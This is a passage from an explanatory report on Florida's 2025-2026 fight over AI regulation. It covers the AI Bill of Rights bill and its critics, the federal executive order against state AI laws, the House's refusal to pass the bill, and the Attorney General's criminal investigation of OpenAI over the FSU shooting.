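Senate President Ben Albritton, also a Republican, said he would not stand in the way of technological progress but that people had a right to know whether they were communicating with a person or a computer. He also called it immoral for a computer to advise someone seeking mental health treatment. The bill would have required such a computer to identify itself but would not have barred it from giving the advice.

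Supporters at the first committee hearing, in January, ranged from the Florida AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, to the Christian Family Coalition, CBS News reported. Ryan Kennedy of the Florida Citizens Alliance, which also backed the bill, told senators that a third of children were choosing AI companions for "serious interactions". He said that some relationships with chatbots, of both adults and minors, had ended in death.

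Senators Erin Grall and Don Gaetz, both Republicans, cast the two votes against the bill. Grall thought it was too weak on schools. She wanted them to get each parent's permission before a child used an AI tool, because busy parents might overlook an opt-out notice. Leek replied that pupils with disabilities and those learning English were already using AI at school, and that an opt-in rule could hurt them if their parents did not respond. He called the opt-out a compromise.

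### Objections to the text

The most detailed criticism came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that was already challenging Florida's social media laws in court. In a letter to the Senate on 9 January, CCIA (2026) argued that the definitions were vague enough to cover customer-service chatbots, workplace software and accessibility tools. Companies unsure whether the law applied to them might withdraw useful services rather than risk a penalty.

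Some of this was overstated, since even the original bill excluded customer-service chatbots from the rules for companions, though the disclosure rule did cover them. Senator Carlos Guillermo Smith, a Democrat, called parts of the bill a step in the right direction but also asked for clearer definitions of AI and chatbots. Leek said he expected to tighten parts of the bill.

The February rewrite narrowed the definition of a companion chatbot. The original definition covered a system that could meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and sustaining a relationship. The revised one added tests for memory, unprompted emotional questions and personalised dialogue. The rewrite kept the broad definitions of a bot and an AI technology company. Some of the Florida Bar's lawyers doubted that any definition of AI would work and preferred rules for particular high-risk uses.

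CCIA also criticized the penalties. It said that "knowing or reckless" was undefined and subjective, and that lawsuits would hurt small companies most. It asked for a chance to correct honest mistakes before punishment. The Senate added the 45-day period for fixing violations, which partly met that request, although the department could refuse to grant it. The department expected the bill to bring more work and asked for $987,062 to pay for four more lawyers and two financial investigators.

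CCIA feared that the bill's likeness provisions would make companies that offer general-purpose AI tools liable for what customers did with those tools. It wanted companies to be liable only if they actually knew of the misuse, and it wanted a system for taking material down on request. The final bill included neither, but it limited liability to those who publicly used a likeness for commercial purposes, which would often mean the advertiser rather than the toolmaker.

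CCIA argued on free-speech grounds that teenagers have a constitutional right to access information, and that the duty to give parents every conversation, combined with heavy penalties, would push companies to ban teenagers altogether. The free-speech organisation FIRE argues more broadly against chatbot bills, saying that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's responses because they result from the expressive choices of the developer who designed it and the user who wrote the prompt. On that view, requiring a parent's permission to use a chatbot resembles requiring permission to read or speak.

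The Senate's own staff noted in their analysis that the First Amendment generally protects minors too, and quoted a federal ruling that a state's power to enforce parents' prohibitions does not let it require parental consent before children can hear or say anything. But some recent decisions had favoured the states. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check their users' ages. That November, a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its limits on children's social media accounts while it considered an appeal. The Texas case is the weaker precedent for the chatbot bill, because a state may keep pornography from children but not most chatbot conversations.

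The hourly notices faced a separate risk of being blocked in court. MultiState's *Inside Florida's “AI Bill of Rights”* pointed to a Colorado law that required social media platforms to show minors pop-up warnings every 30 minutes. A federal judge blocked it as a likely First Amendment violation. Florida could have answered that "you are not talking to a human" is a plain fact, and courts are usually more willing to let governments require factual disclosures. That defence would have been weaker for the notices' reminder to take a break, which is advice.

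CCIA's last objection was that different rules in each state would make it harder for companies to offer the same service nationwide. Leek answered that if neither Florida nor Congress acted, children and vulnerable adults would have no such protections. He also said the bill matched what Trump wanted. The president's December order partly supported this claim, because it directed officials not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, but that exception did not clearly cover the bill's rules for adults' data or customer-service bots.

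### The bill's failure in the House

The Senate's bill reached the House on 5 March, with little more than a week of the session left. Speaker Danny Perez, who wanted the federal government to take the lead, did not bring it to a vote, and it died on 13 March. House Bills 1395 and 659 died in subcommittees. DeSantis then tried to revive the package through a special session.

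## The federal campaign against state AI laws and the Florida House's refusal, December 2025 to April 2026

When Speaker Danny Perez kept the AI Bill of Rights from a House vote in March 2026, he cited the White House's view that AI was a federal matter. President Trump had made that view official policy on 11 December 2025, a week after DeSantis announced his proposal.

On 8 December, Trump posted that there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI and that he would sign an executive order that week. The news overshadowed an "AI week" that Perez had planned for the Florida House, with 14 committee hearings on the technology's effects in fields such as farming, education and criminal justice. According to Route Fifty's *'AI Week' crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025), the House intended the hearings only as a study, because its members already thought the federal government should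 set AI policy. DeSantis replied online within hours that an executive order could not displace state legislation, and he doubted that Congress had the votes to do so.

Congress had already failed twice to block state AI laws. In the summer of 2025 the US House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt to use the annual defence bill also failed, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's executive order*. Some Republicans were among those who resisted. Michigan Public (2025) quoted Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri calling the defence-bill measure "a terrible provision", and reported that Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, wanted an executive order that left state laws alone.

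### The terms of the executive order

The stated aim of Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would keep the United States ahead in AI. Trump complained that fifty sets of state rules were hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models or regulating beyond their borders. He wanted Congress to pass a national standard, and meanwhile told federal officials to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

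President Trump gave the US attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, some of which the task force might challenge.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to deny states on that list "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD). Congress created BEAD in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. Other federal agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to pass or enforce a conflicting AI law.

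Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telecommunications, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. His main example of such a law was a Colorado act against "algorithmic discrimination", which he argued might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

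Finally, the order required two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. They could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data-centre matters, or how a state's own government buys and uses AI. Much of Florida's agenda fell into these categories, including the parental controls and government contract limits in Senate Bill 482 and the separate data-centre bill that became law.

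However, the exceptions apply only to the draft legislation. Bullock (2025), who writes for the legal research group LawAI, points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the sections on lawsuits and funding have no such exceptions, so the task force could still sue a state over a child-safety law. Some conservative commentators thought federal agencies would choose to leave such laws alone. Bullock doubted that they could do so consistently, since states could recast many of the laws the White House most disliked as protections for children.

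### What Washington could do to a Florida statute

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. If Florida had enacted Senate Bill 482, companies would have had to obey it unless Congress or a court intervened, even if the Commerce Department had put it at the top of its list.

An act of Congress would have been the surest way to displace the law, but Trump's allies had twice failed to find the votes. A federal agency can sometimes override state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it authority over the subject. Bullock doubted that the FCC had such authority over AI, because the statute it administers covers telecommunications services and AI is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of federal preemption whom Bullock cites, thought the commission "highly unlikely" to succeed.

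The FTC's route also looked weak. A policy statement generally cannot override state law by itself, and Bullock found no case in which the commission had used the federal ban on deception to displace a state consumer-protection or civil-rights law. The theory would have fit Florida's bill especially poorly, because the bill's main disclosure rule required chatbots to tell users, truthfully, that they were not human.

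The task force could also sue under the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long held that the clause also limits what states may do to that trade even when Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, called the dormant commerce clause, chiefly forbids states to favour their own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court indicated that a state law will generally survive unless it discriminates in this way. Florida's chatbot rules would have applied equally to a company in Miami and one in San Francisco. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, an article on the conservative news site The Daily Signal, noted that state AI laws do not favour local businesses over outside ones.

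Supporters of the order could cite an older precedent, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that an even-handed state law is still invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The case concerned an Arizona rule that would have required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. The court distinguished that rule from safety laws, where it had long accepted local regulation. To win against Florida, the government would have had to persuade a judge that the cost of getting parents' consent and sending alerts clearly outweighed the benefit of protecting children. The bill was probably more vulnerable to free-speech objections.

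Bullock thought the funding threat more likely than the lawsuits to change what states did. BEAD is worth $42.45 billion nationally, and estimates put the non-deployment share at more than $21 billion. States could argue that Congress never authorised the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money over chatbot laws. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island accepted a similar argument, ruling that the Transportation Department could not condition its grants on cooperation with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes the Commerce Department's decisions unusually hard to challenge, and even a state that eventually won might wait years for its money. Republican leaders also had a political reason to avoid fighting a Republican president.

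### One national rule or many state ones

The administration's first argument for a single rule was the number of state laws. E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* reported that 38 states had adopted about 100 AI laws, and quoted David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, calling the result a "confusing patchwork of regulation". Trump argued that companies could not be expected to seek 50 approvals, and that the country would not keep its lead over its competitors if they had to.

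The Florida bill shows how the problem could arise. California already required companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours that they should take a break and were not talking to a person, as the Florida Senate's staff noted in April. Florida would have required the same reminder every hour. A company could have run two versions of its product, or used the hourly reminder everywhere, in effect applying Florida's rule to minors in other states. Neither option would have cost a large company much. The argument for one national rule is stronger for small companies. It is also stronger when state laws differ in their definitions or in how they require a model to work, because a company may then need separate legal advice and engineering for each state.

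Opponents of the order replied that there was no national rule for states to defer to. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March 2026 that state-led efforts were "fully consistent with conservative principles". They objected to federal officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon bills on AI safety. Michael Toscano, who works on technology at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, suspected that the White House wanted to prevent Republican states from passing serious protections because these would raise the standard Congress had to match.

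At Florida Atlantic University on 15 December, DeSantis argued that only Congress could block state laws, and that Florida's plans were in any case "very consistent" with Trump's executive order. *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order* (Costeines, 2025) reported that DeSantis did not expect a commerce clause suit against Florida and thought the state would win one. His legal argument was sound, but he overstated his case when he claimed that the order encouraged states to adopt many of the measures he wanted. The order only left child safety and a few other subjects out of a proposal to Congress.

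Much of this dispute depended on how soon Congress would act. Waiting for a national law would do Florida little harm if one was close, and would spare companies rules that might soon be void, but if it was years away, the state would have to rely on general consumer law in the meantime.

The federal effort was behind schedule when Florida's special session began. The Justice Department had created its task force on 9 January, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). But the list of onerous state laws, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement, all due by 11 March, had not appeared by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The White House sent Congress its proposed framework on 20 March, but Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

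That same day, 24 April, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The order had named the commerce clause among its main grounds for suing, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* observed that the department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate trade. The case gave little indication of how a suit over child-safety rules would fare. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. The department was therefore willing to oppose some state laws against sexual deepfakes.

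### The special session

DeSantis had called a special session on 7 January, before the regular one began, to redraw Florida's congressional districts. On 15 April he added AI and exemptions from vaccine requirements to the agenda and rescheduled the session for 28 April to 1 May. If he had not added them, the legislature could have taken up either subject only with the agreement of two-thirds of each chamber. In his proclamation (Florida Governor's Office, 2026), he asked for an AI Bill of Rights and for rules to keep records of investigations into AI harms confidential.

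Perez sounded unmoved on television the following Sunday, saying that neither the executive order nor proposed federal legislation called for states to "have 50 different proposals on artificial intelligence", FlaglerLive reported. Three days later, DeSantis told reporters in Jacksonville that voters would ask why the House was siding with large technology companies. He cited a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, over which Attorney General Uthmeier had just opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026) reported that the accused gunman had exchanged messages with ChatGPT minutes before the attack.

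Senator Jason Brodeur, a Republican from Lake Mary, filed Senate Bill 2D on 24 April. He later told colleagues it was the same bill they had passed in March. A companion bill, Senate Bill 4D, covered confidential records. Florida's government records are public by default, and the state constitution requires any new exemption to pass in a separate bill with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In a memo on 24 April, Senate President Ben Albritton told senators that the chamber would pass the AI legislation, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida lawmakers return to tackle AI regulation amid pressure from DeSantis*.

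About an hour before the session opened on 28 April, DeSantis released a 30-second video calling AI billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", a reference to the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He used it to ask whether legislators would vote for the public or for the billionaires. Within minutes of opening the House, Perez told members that it would not take up AI or vaccines, because no House member had filed a bill on either subject before the session began. He said they would vote on the congressional map the next day and go home.

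The Senate went ahead anyway, withdrawing the AI bill from the Rules Committee, which was due to consider it that afternoon, and passing it 37 to 1. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) reports that senators also approved the confidentiality bill 33 to 4 but did not advance the vaccine measure. The AI bill reached the House the same day and died in a subcommittee on 29 April, according to the official history in the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026). It would have allowed minors to use companion chatbots with a parent's consent, though some news reports described it as a ban.

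Senator Erin Grall again voted against the bill because she thought it too weak. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills on first day* (2026) reported that she repeated her objection to the school opt-out and criticised the bill for not giving individuals a right to sue. The second criticism did not fully apply to the companion-chatbot rules, which would have let minors claim damages. Grall feared that parents would believe the legislature had protected their children when it had not.

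### Why the House refused

Perez's preference for federal regulation is the best-supported explanation for the refusal, though it does not explain everything the House did. His colleagues were already calling AI a federal matter in December. In February, Perez told reporters that the federal government had "first dibs" and that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech". He repeated the federal argument in March, and on 28 April he added that AI was a national-security concern bigger than any one state. Sam Garrison, the Republican in line to succeed him as speaker, agreed.

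The order only partly supported this position. In it, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, so the House could have passed the bill's rules for minors and dropped the rest without contradicting him. The House had also approved the data-centre law in the regular session, despite Perez's doubts about state technology policy. Data centres were on the same list of exceptions as child safety, so the order's exceptions don't account for why the House legislated on one and not the other.

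White House pressure may help explain the difference. The Daily Signal, citing unnamed sources, reported in February that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the AI Bill of Rights. A White House official replied that the administration supported regulation to protect minors and called any reporting otherwise "fatally flawed". The report is plausible because the White House had just said in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. But a source close to the Florida House leadership told The Daily Signal that Perez had opposed the bill before the White House contacted him, and the House's position in December supports that account. The contact probably did not cause his opposition, but it may have made him less willing to compromise.

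Perez told members that the House had no bill, which was true but explains very little about its refusal. None of the four committees assigned House Bill 1395, the House version in the regular session, ever heard it, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026). The House also did not need its own bill in April, because the Senate sent one over that day and Perez could have brought it to the floor. The missing bill does show how little open support DeSantis had in the chamber. He complained that no House member had filed a proposal in the nearly two weeks since he expanded the session. Members may have disliked the policy or been unwilling to defy their speaker, but the public record does not show which.

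Perez and DeSantis had also been feuding since Perez became speaker and began asserting the House's independence from a governor it had rarely refused. In March, News From The States attributed the AI bill's failure to tension between the House and the Senate, which had also stalled budget talks. In April, the House rejected DeSantis's vaccine proposal in the same announcement as the AI bill. Trump's AI policy does not explain the vaccine decision, for which Perez gave a separate reason, saying he was uncomfortable with children attending school unvaccinated against diseases such as measles. The House still took up the congressional map, another of the governor's priorities, so the feud alone cannot explain which proposals the House refused, though it probably made refusing easier.

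The evidence that industry money had influence is mostly its timing. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), campaigns for lighter AI regulation. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. The PAC had pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a congressman running to succeed DeSantis as governor. Jax Today (2026) reported that the PAC gave $3 million to an affiliated Florida committee on 4 March, the day the Senate first passed the AI bill.

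The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026) reported that the group endorsed Perez, Garrison and a third Florida House Republican, Fiona McFarland, on 23 April, five days before the refusal. Perez had declared his opposition weeks earlier, so the endorsement could not have caused it, but it may have rewarded him or shown other Republicans that opposing the bill would bring them support. Donalds had no vote in the Florida House. None of this shows that Perez changed his position for money, though Representative Anna Eskamani, an Orlando Democrat, blamed the technology companies' influence for Washington's inaction.

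House leaders left open the possibility of acting later. The Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* quoted Perez as hoping the federal government would take the lead, but adding that if it did not, "the state's got to do what we have to do". WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026) attributed the first part of that remark to Garrison. Perez expected Congress to address AI "soon". Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that in June a Republican and a Democrat in the US House released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The bill, as worded, might not have affected rules about who could open a chatbot account.

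Brodeur considered his bill "probably dead" for now but expected the legislature to return to AI every year. DeSantis could call more special sessions until he left office in January 2027. A Republican operative said in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) that DeSantis could also wait until November, when Perez would no longer be speaker. He would then have to persuade Garrison, who had stood beside Perez on 28 April and supported the refusal.

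## The criminal investigation of OpenAI and the proposal to punish AI companies for crimes, spring to September 2026

On 21 April 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Caputo (2026) reported in *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting* that it appeared to be the first criminal investigation of the company. The announcement came a week before the House refused for the second time to take up the AI Bill of Rights.

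### The shooting and the chat logs

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University's student union and wounded five or six others, depending on the account. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (Payne, 2025) reported that he pleaded not guilty.

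The local state attorney, Jack Campbell, is prosecuting Ikner and seeking the death penalty. The trial was due to start in October 2026, but WTXL, a Tallahassee television station, reported that it had been moved to 8 June 2027, partly because the defence was still working on questions about Ikner's mental state. Uthmeier's Office of Statewide Prosecution is handling the investigation of OpenAI separately.

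Court filings in the murder case list more than 200 AI messages as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The Florida Phoenix reviewed more than 13,000 messages. For about a year, Ikner had confided in ChatGPT, often about his appearance and feelings of worthlessness. On the day of the attack, he asked it about firearms, the busiest time at the student union and how the country would react to a shooting at the university. He sent his last question a few minutes before the shooting began.

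Uthmeier said the chatbot had given the gunman "significant advice". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, called the shooting a tragedy but said ChatGPT was not responsible for it. She said the chatbot had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity. These accounts are partly compatible, because publicly available facts can still help someone plan an attack. The legal dispute is mainly about whether anyone at OpenAI is to blame for that help.

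### How the inquiry became criminal

Uthmeier had opened a civil inquiry on 9 April, twelve days before the criminal one. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General opened an investigation into OpenAI over alleged harms*, it covered the shooting, harm to children, and the risk that OpenAI's data and technology could reach foreign adversaries such as the Chinese Communist Party. Jacksonville Today (2026) reported that he promised subpoenas. Some later accounts merge the two inquiries. For example, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) dates the criminal investigation to 9 April.

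The criminal investigation followed prosecutors' initial review of the chat logs. On 27 April, Uthmeier extended it to the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students that month. According to investigators, the man accused of killing them had asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours would hear a gunshot.

In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office said prosecutors had demanded all of OpenAI's policies and internal training materials from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisational charts and lists of ChatGPT staff on three dates up to the day of the shooting, and for everything OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting. Caputo reported that Uthmeier was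 also preparing a subpoena for Ikner's account information.

Prosecutors could use the policies to learn what OpenAI told its staff to do about a dangerous user, and the staff lists to identify people to question. The policy request also covers the year after the shooting, so they could see whether the company later changed its rules. Uthmeier told reporters that he wanted to establish "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what".

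OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement after the shooting to share information about the suspect's account and was still cooperating. In June, Uthmeier also filed a civil lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and his office said the criminal investigation was ongoing. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reported on 8 September that the investigation was still under way and that Uthmeier expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week. He had not announced charges against OpenAI or any of its employees.

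### Who counts as a party to a crime

Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that someone then commits or attempts is a principal in the first degree and can be punished as if they had committed it themselves. The helper does not have to be at the scene. A man who lends a friend a gun for a planned murder can therefore face the same murder charge as the friend.

Uthmeier applied this rule to ChatGPT. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) quoted him as saying that if the bot were a person, prosecutors would charge it as a principal in first-degree murder. He accepted that it was not a person and called the investigation "uncharted territory", but said that holding corporations liable for crimes was not new.

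Besides help, Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime take place, and words or acts meant to bring it about. A shop assistant who sells ammunition to a stranger without knowing of any plan is not a party to what the stranger does with it. Uthmeier's comparison works best for a person who had read all of Ikner's messages that morning and kept answering. That person would find it hard to claim ignorance, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

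ChatGPT's replies can help a gunman, but the law does not treat software as capable of criminal intent. To convict OpenAI as a principal to murder, prosecutors would have to connect those replies to a guilty state of mind in its employees. No employee wrote the replies. The employees made the relevant decisions months or years earlier, when they trained the model and set its safeguards for hundreds of millions of users, and they may never have heard of Ikner.

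Corporate prosecutions usually avoid this problem because a person carried out the conduct, and courts can attribute to a company what its employees did and knew in the course of their work. The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, cited Purdue Pharma's role in the opioid crisis and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In each case, executives, salespeople or engineers made the choices. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that the FSU case was unusually difficult because a product had "encouraged this crime".

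### What OpenAI would have to have known

Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, call criminal intent the central difficulty. In their view, a developer could be criminally liable if it intended the AI to help with wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks in the AI's design. It might not be liable for a truly unforeseeable misuse that occurred despite reasonable precautions.

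These states of mind would not all support the same charge. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen, so the murder theory would probably require at least knowledge of what Ikner planned, and even knowledge is not always enough. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, discusses *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case about a man whose telephone answering service took calls for prostitutes. He admitted knowing what some of his customers did, but the court held that knowingly supplying them with an ordinary service did not by itself prove that he intended to further their crimes.

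The case does not bind Florida's courts, and part of its reasoning could count against OpenAI. The offence in that case, prostitution, was minor, and the California court suggested that knowingly supplying someone who was planning a serious crime might be enough to infer intent. But Lauria knew about particular customers, and a general awareness that some of ChatGPT's users will be violent falls far short of knowing that this user was about to attack this university.

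Evidence that OpenAI employees had seen Ikner's messages before the attack would greatly strengthen the state's case. Employees reportedly did see the alleged attacker's posts before an attack in British Columbia that killed eight people in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal, as Michigan Public recounted, found that OpenAI's systems had flagged the posts and that worried staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided not to. OpenAI had banned the alleged attacker's account months before the attack. In the FSU case, OpenAI has told a federal court hearing a private lawsuit that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

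If prosecutors cannot prove knowledge of this kind, they could try a charge based on recklessness or negligence, which the legal experts AFP consulted considered most plausible. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a known risk. AFP noted that such charges are often misdemeanours with light sentences. Florida's manslaughter law is harsher. It makes it a felony to kill someone through "culpable negligence", which is roughly a reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would then not have to show that OpenAI meant to help Ikner, but they would have to show that its recklessness caused the deaths, even though someone else deliberately fired the gun.

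Tokson thought such a case would in practice need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough. The subpoenas seem designed to find such documents. Ramsden and Loring compare the evidence prosecutors might want with the record in a New Mexico civil case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Jurors in that case heard evidence that Meta had been warned repeatedly about specific harms to children and had kept the design choices that caused them. They found Meta liable, but prosecutors would have to prove a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, stressed that higher burden to AFP.

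Prosecutors might also argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind, meaning it suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company might fit that description if it switched off a warning system because the alerts were inconvenient, but it would not if it ran a reasonable system that missed Ikner's messages.

Uthmeier's phrase "should have done what" suggests a different argument, that OpenAI failed to act. He said in September that the conversations should have raised a red flag for law enforcement. But American criminal law rarely punishes a failure to prevent someone else's crime unless a statute or a special relationship creates a duty to act.

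The Gree case, which Rinkerman describes, shows how much easier it is to prosecute when such a duty exists. Federal law requires companies to report dangerous defects in consumer products immediately. Two executives learned that their dehumidifiers could catch fire, but they did not report the defect and kept selling them for at least six months. A judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison in 2025. Gree companies agreed to a $91 million criminal resolution. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone wanted a fire. None of the AI laws that Florida had passed by September 2026 required a chatbot company to report a dangerous user or a dangerous flaw in its model.

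### The objections to a prosecution

*Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that Ikner could have found the same information through a basic internet search, and that it was silly to imagine he would have given up without ChatGPT. It also argued that training ChatGPT to refuse questions about guns or past shootings would make it less useful to people with innocent reasons for asking, and would not stop a determined criminal.

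The availability of the information elsewhere would not defeat the murder theory, because someone who knowingly helps a murderer is generally still an accomplice even if the murderer could have managed alone. It would be a much better defence to manslaughter, where prosecutors would have to show that the company's conduct caused the deaths. It also makes intent harder to prove, since providing public facts is ordinary behaviour for a reference tool.

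Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compared OpenAI to a carmaker, which nobody would hold responsible when a driver uses its car to commit manslaughter. Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) quoted her as placing responsibility on the user who breaks the terms of service. The comparison is only partly convincing, because ChatGPT's replies depended on what Ikner typed, while a car receives no messages about what its driver intends. OpenAI could in principle have designed ChatGPT to respond differently as the conversation became more alarming.

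Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, expected Uthmeier to struggle and worried about the consequences for privacy. If companies risk prosecution for missing a future killer, they have a strong reason to monitor everyone's conversations and guess who might be dangerous. Among hundreds of millions of users, even a very accurate system would wrongly flag many people, such as crime novelists and frightened students. Ramsden and Loring likewise note that courts have been wary of duties that would require companies to monitor users pervasively or suppress lawful but troubling speech.

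Mary Anne Franks of George Washington University's law school called the investigation "an incredibly important case" for drawing attention to the dangers of chatbots, whatever its outcome. Tokson thought a conviction could badly damage a company's reputation even if the sentence was modest, but that civil lawsuits might be a more practical way to make companies design their products carefully. Garrett called regulation "a much more sensible system" than prosecution.

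### The September proposal

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed changing the law to create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes. He was speaking in Tampa with Mark Glass, the commissioner of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement. Uthmeier acknowledged that the state "can't lock up a company" but argued that it could punish one in other ways (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*).

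The proposal would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), this includes companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Uthmeier said it could also reach social media companies that use AI. Read broadly, "distributes" could cover a small Florida business that puts another company's chatbot on its website, even though a distributor may have little power over how the system behaves.

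A convicted company could face large fines, payments to victims and a court-ordered monitor. In some cases a court could suspend its business in Florida. Suspension would probably be the most serious threat to a company of OpenAI's size, because the company would lose access to one of the country's largest states. Florida's consumer-protection law already lets a judge restrict a company's activities in a civil case, so the proposal would mainly let courts impose such measures after a criminal conviction.

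Uthmeier's office did not publish the text of a bill, and news reports differ on what conduct it would punish. The Capitolist wrote of AI systems that "participated" in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* referred to products that "aid or abet" crimes, while WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (2026) described chatbots that "facilitate or commit" them. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) described the proposal most broadly, as covering products that people use to facilitate crimes. A chatbot that corrected the spelling in a scam email for a fraudster would have facilitated the fraud, but few people would say that it had aided and abetted it.

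The office also did not say what a company would have to know or intend. Uthmeier said only that the proposal would focus on the actions and words of AI systems, and that he did not want to ban AI. He was still working on the details with legislators and said several of them were interested.

Glass supported the proposal at the press conference, citing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, voice cloning and malware. Melissa Sims, a nurse consultant, called for "accountability from the start". She said police had arrested her in 2025 over a screenshot of a fake text message without checking the original, and that it took her months to get the case dismissed. A law against chatbots that aid crimes would not make investigators check a screenshot. If an AI tool made the fake, the law might apply to the company behind the tool.

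### Whether the proposal would close the gap

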